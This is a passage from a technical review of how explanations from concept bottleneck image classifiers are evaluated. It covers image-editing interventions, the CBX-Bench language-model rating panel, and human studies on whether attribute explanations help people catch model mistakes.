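If the explanation for a bird image includes "NOT a red crest on the head", the user could paint a red crest on the bird and see whether the score for "cardinal" rises. As a control, the user could paint an equally large red patch on a branch instead. If the patch raises the score as much as the crest does, the classifier is responding to the colour red wherever it appears.

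For a descriptor classifier, the crest text also needs to be compared with the other cardinal texts, because they all contain the word "cardinal". Suppose the edit raises the similarity of "cardinal which has a red crest" from 0.240 to 0.272, and the average of the other cardinal texts from 0.240 to 0.266. Then 0.026 of the 0.032 rise is common to all the cardinal texts, probably because the whole picture now looks more like a cardinal, and only 0.006 is specific to the crest text. The missing crest did help to keep "cardinal" from winning, but the bar labelled "red crest" would be a poor measure of how much it helped.

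## What ratings by people and by language models can show

Editing pictures takes time and access to the classifier, so many researchers ask people to judge the explanations instead. A rater typically sees the photograph, the predicted class and the attributes with the largest contributions, often with numbers beside them. The rater scores the explanation or picks the better of two. Raters can check whether the attributes match the picture, but they can't run the classifier on a changed picture or see what the explanation leaves out.

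### How CBX-Bench ranks explanations

*CBX-Bench* ranks attribute classifiers by such ratings, which come from language models that accept images. To check how well these ratings agree with people's, the researchers first ran a human study on 300 photographs of birds, objects and places. The study compared the label-free model, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite, a 2026 method that tries to fix common problems in training such models. Raters, mostly students, saw a photograph with its true class, along with the predictions and top five attributes of two of the classifiers. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons, and all three agreed on only 283 (31%).

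The panel consists of five small open-weight models: two versions of Qwen3.5, two of Gemma 4 and one of InternVL3.5. Each scores one explanation at a time from 1 ("extremely poor") to 9 ("excellent"), and the program computes

quality = (sum of the five scores − 5) / 40

Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33 and give a quality of 0.70. The researchers also tried showing the models two explanations at once, as they had with people, but swapping the order changed 17% to 33% of the answers.

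| Human judgments | Panel agrees (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 70.7 | 50.0 |
| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9 | 34.9 |
| Unanimous clear preferences | 83.3 | 50.0 |

The panel clearly does better than chance, but these figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers compared 21 combinations of rating scale and judge and chose the one that agreed best with the same human judgments. The advantage of using five models is also uncertain. The best single model reached 63.3% on clear preferences. With ties included, it reached 57.5%, slightly more than the panel. Adding five scores together seldom produces a tie, which helps the panel when people had a clear preference.

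The ranking includes two classifiers that weren't in the human study. CaBM writes a caption for the picture and classifies the caption, and V2C-CBM builds its attribute list from images.

| Quality (class accuracy, %) | CUB | ImageNet, 100 classes | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.709 (76.9) | 0.737 (75.1) | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 (75.8) | 0.553 (73.2) | 0.582 (41.9) |
| CBM-Suite | 0.491 (86.7) | 0.550 (81.6) | 0.605 (54.6) |
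| Label-free model | 0.486 (74.3) | 0.500 (72.0) | 0.596 (43.7) |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 (83.0) | 0.371 (84.1) | – |

V2C-CBM has the highest accuracy on ImageNet and the lowest quality rating, so the ratings don't simply follow accuracy. But no person rated the explanations in first or last place on birds and objects, so those positions depend on the panel alone. Three of CaBM's four researchers also worked on CBX-Bench. CaBM may have an advantage because words from a caption are likely to describe something visible. Several of the other gaps, such as 0.553 against 0.550, are too small to interpret with 100 images per data set.

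### The "concept faithfulness" criterion

The panel's instructions list four criteria: whether the attributes are relevant to the class, are faithful, cover different aspects, and justify the prediction. For "concept faithfulness", the question is "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative importance?" The version for comparing two explanations mentions "true" importance, but defines this as the importance a human expert would assign.

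Both wordings describe plausibility. A bird expert may know that the bill is the best way to identify a puffin without knowing whether the classifier used the bill. If the classifier used the cliff, a faithful chart would give the cliff a large weight, and raters would score the chart lower for it.

CBX-Bench also rescales the top five contributions to add up to 1, so raters can't see how much the other attributes contribute, information that could have helped them. In one of the label-free model's bird explanations, the five displayed attributes contribute 5.50 in total, including 1.96 from "a yellow head", and all the others contribute 5.53. The yellow head supplies 18% of the overall total but would appear as 36% after rescaling.

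To enter a new classifier, its developers submit its predictions and attribute contributions for the fixed set of images. The panel scores what they submit without running the classifier. A developer could therefore raise the score by giving an implausible attribute a more sensible name, without changing any of the classifier's decisions. *CBX-Bench* warns that its rankings compare explanations as displayed and don't prove that the top one is fully faithful.

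### A convincing explanation and an odd one

A rating and an intervention can disagree, as in this example with two invented classifiers. One labels a photograph "fire engine" and the other labels a photograph of a fish "tench". Each classifier's chart of attribute scores lists its first attribute as contributing 1.5 points of the label's margin over the nearest alternative.

| | Fire engine | Tench |
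|---|---|---|
| Displayed attributes | ladder on the roof, red bodywork, flashing lights | human fingers, green jacket, scaly body |
| Likely rating, 1 to 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Original margin | 2.0 over "lorry" | 1.2 over "carp" |
| Margin without the first attribute in the picture | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Margin after a control edit | −0.3 (the word "FIRE" painted out) | 1.2 (an equal area of background painted out) |

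The "ladder" score mostly measures the lettering on the door. Painting out the ladder lowers the margin by only 0.1, while painting out the lettering changes the answer to "lorry". A rater would still approve the scores, because the ladder, the red paint and the lights are all visible in the image.

Fingers are a strange reason to call a fish a tench, but this classifier learned from photographs of anglers holding up their catch. Painting out the fingers lowers the margin by exactly the 1.5 points in the chart and changes the answer to "carp", so the explanation is faithful, at least about the fingers. It also reveals a serious fault in the classifier. Someone who chose between the two charts by rating would keep the other one, which is misleading.

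### What human raters preferred

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two studies with paid online raters. In one, three raters for each of the ImageNet model's 4,505 attributes judged whether its name matched its ten highest-scoring images. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for automatically named units of an ordinary network. Four of the researchers repeated the test on a sample without knowing which model each unit came from. They gave lower ratings (3.66 and 3.30) but preferred the same model. These results are fair evidence that many names fit the top images, but that is only a weak check of what the scores measure.

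The other study compared explanations of single decisions, using 350 images, three rival models and three raters per comparison. Raters found the label-free model's explanation more reasonable than an ordinary network's in about 65% of cases. The researchers then removed every rater who had given an inconsistent answer, such as calling two explanations equally reasonable and then giving a reason for preferring one. This raised the figure to 74% against a standard network and 79% against one with a sparse last layer. The removal may have discarded many "equal" votes, which would by itself raise the percentages.

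The third comparison was with a dense version of the label-free model, which had no limit on nonzero weights. The top five attributes often explain 60% to 70% of a decision in the sparse model but only a few percent in the dense one. Raters had no clear preference. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected the sparse model to be preferred. They suggest that it wasn't because the two models often have similar top attributes and the test ignores how much of the decision these explain. The result is probably the best direct evidence that ratings can miss a large difference in faithfulness.

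Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar study comparing VLG-CBM's explanations with those of two rivals, the label-free model and LM4CV. Each comparison used 200 images, with three raters per image. A score of 3 meant that the two explanations were equally reasonable, and 5 meant that VLG-CBM's was strongly better. The average score was 3.33 against the label-free model and 3.38 against LM4CV, with a standard deviation of 1.54 both times. VLG-CBM's advantage is therefore real but modest, and individual answers varied a lot.

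The two averages are nearly the same, although keeping only five attributes per class changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions and 98% of LM4CV's. The researchers sensibly left LaBo out of the study because its top five attributes explain so little of the decision, but they knew this from the attributes' contributions, and their raters could not have discovered it.

### Whether attributes help people catch mistakes

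A study can measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation, instead of asking for an opinion. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the image task, 342 people sorted photographs of two sparrow species with the help of a model that used six attributes. Each person saw eight birds that the model classified correctly and two that it misclassified. The last column is partly calculated from the other two, so most of its figures could be off by about four points.

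| Accuracy (%) | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Model's answer only | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Answer and attributes | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Answer and attributes that users can change | 83 | 89 | 60 |

People who saw the attributes did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than those who saw only the model's answer. The gain came from birds that the model got right. On birds it got wrong, the groups did not differ significantly, and people without help may have done best. Seeing the attributes seems to have made people more willing to accept the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

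Letting people change the attributes may help more. About a third of those who could do this never did, and without them the group's accuracy was 86% overall and 65% on the model's mistakes. The overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of people who saw only the model's answer (p = .049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who change attributes may also look more carefully at the bird. They think this can't explain the whole gain, because leaving out people who never changed an attribute made no comparable difference in their other task, sorting honest emails from fraudulent ones.

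In the email task, seeing the attributes did help people when the model was wrong. People who saw the attributes but couldn't change them were right on 68% of the wrongly classified emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = .047). It is unclear why emails and birds gave different results, but possibly people know more about emails and could tell when a listed attribute made no sense.

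Showing wrong attributes may also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, each wrong attribute lowered the odds of accepting a correct answer by 28% among people who couldn't change the attributes. This effect wasn't significant on its own (p = .415), but it differed significantly from the effect in the group that could change them (p = .042).

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin conditions and 104 others play Blackjack with advice from a model that read pictures of the cards. Explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and some people trusted the model when they shouldn't have. The dermatology study had no group without attributes,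 so it can't show what the attributes contributed.

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a study in which 32 people said whether a model had classified a product image correctly and whether its explanation was helpful. An explanation that a person found helpful counted as "effective" if the person was right about whether the prediction was correct, and as "misleading" otherwise. Only 3.1% of the attribute model's explanations were misleading.

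This is more informative than a helpfulness rating, but it depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a trusting user accepts every answer and calls every explanation helpful. Then 95% of the explanations count as effective and 5% as misleading, even if they consist of random words. Adding a comparison group that sees the predictions without explanations would show whether the explanations affect users' decisions.

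### Good uses for ratings

Ratings work best when raters answer specific questions that they have the information to answer.

| Question for the rater | Problem it can find |
|---|---|
| Could any photograph show this attribute? | Non-visual attributes, such as "a loud caw" |
| Does this photograph show it? | False attributes |
| Do two of the attributes mean the same thing? | Redundant attributes |
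| Would the class score rise or fall if this attribute's score went up? | A display that users misread |

*Language in a Bottle* (2022), the paper that introduced LaBo, used 477 raters to find invalid attributes, collecting three ratings per attribute for a total of $2,100. People can also find attributes that make sense but shouldn't matter. In a study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), researchers added some likely bad attributes to a post-hoc model's list, and people then marked the irrelevant ones among those the model relied on. The model's weights showed which attributes it used, so people only had to judge whether it should use them.

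Redundant entries in an explanation can hide the main reason for a decision. One of the label-free model's bird explanations, for example, lists the absence of black and white colouring twice in different words. Neither entry ranks first, but together they contribute 2.67, compared with 1.77 for the top-ranked reason. A program that compares only the numbers would miss this repetition, which a rater would spot at once.

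The last question in the table tests whether people understand the chart, and the sign of the weight determines the correct answer. In the zebra example, a reader might think "NOT tusks" with a contribution of +0.9 means that tusks favour "zebra". If many people make that mistake, the display needs different wording, even if the numbers are faithful.

The length of an explanation also matters. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested how well 100 people could reason with explanations of 8, 16 or 32 attributes, while another 25 saw example images instead. For the 32-attribute explanations, the researchers cut the number of images from ten to five because the full study was too long and overwhelming.

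Researchers can also check the raters by shuffling the contributions among the attributes in some charts and showing those charts to different people. If the ratings stay the same, the raters are judging the words and ignoring the numbers.
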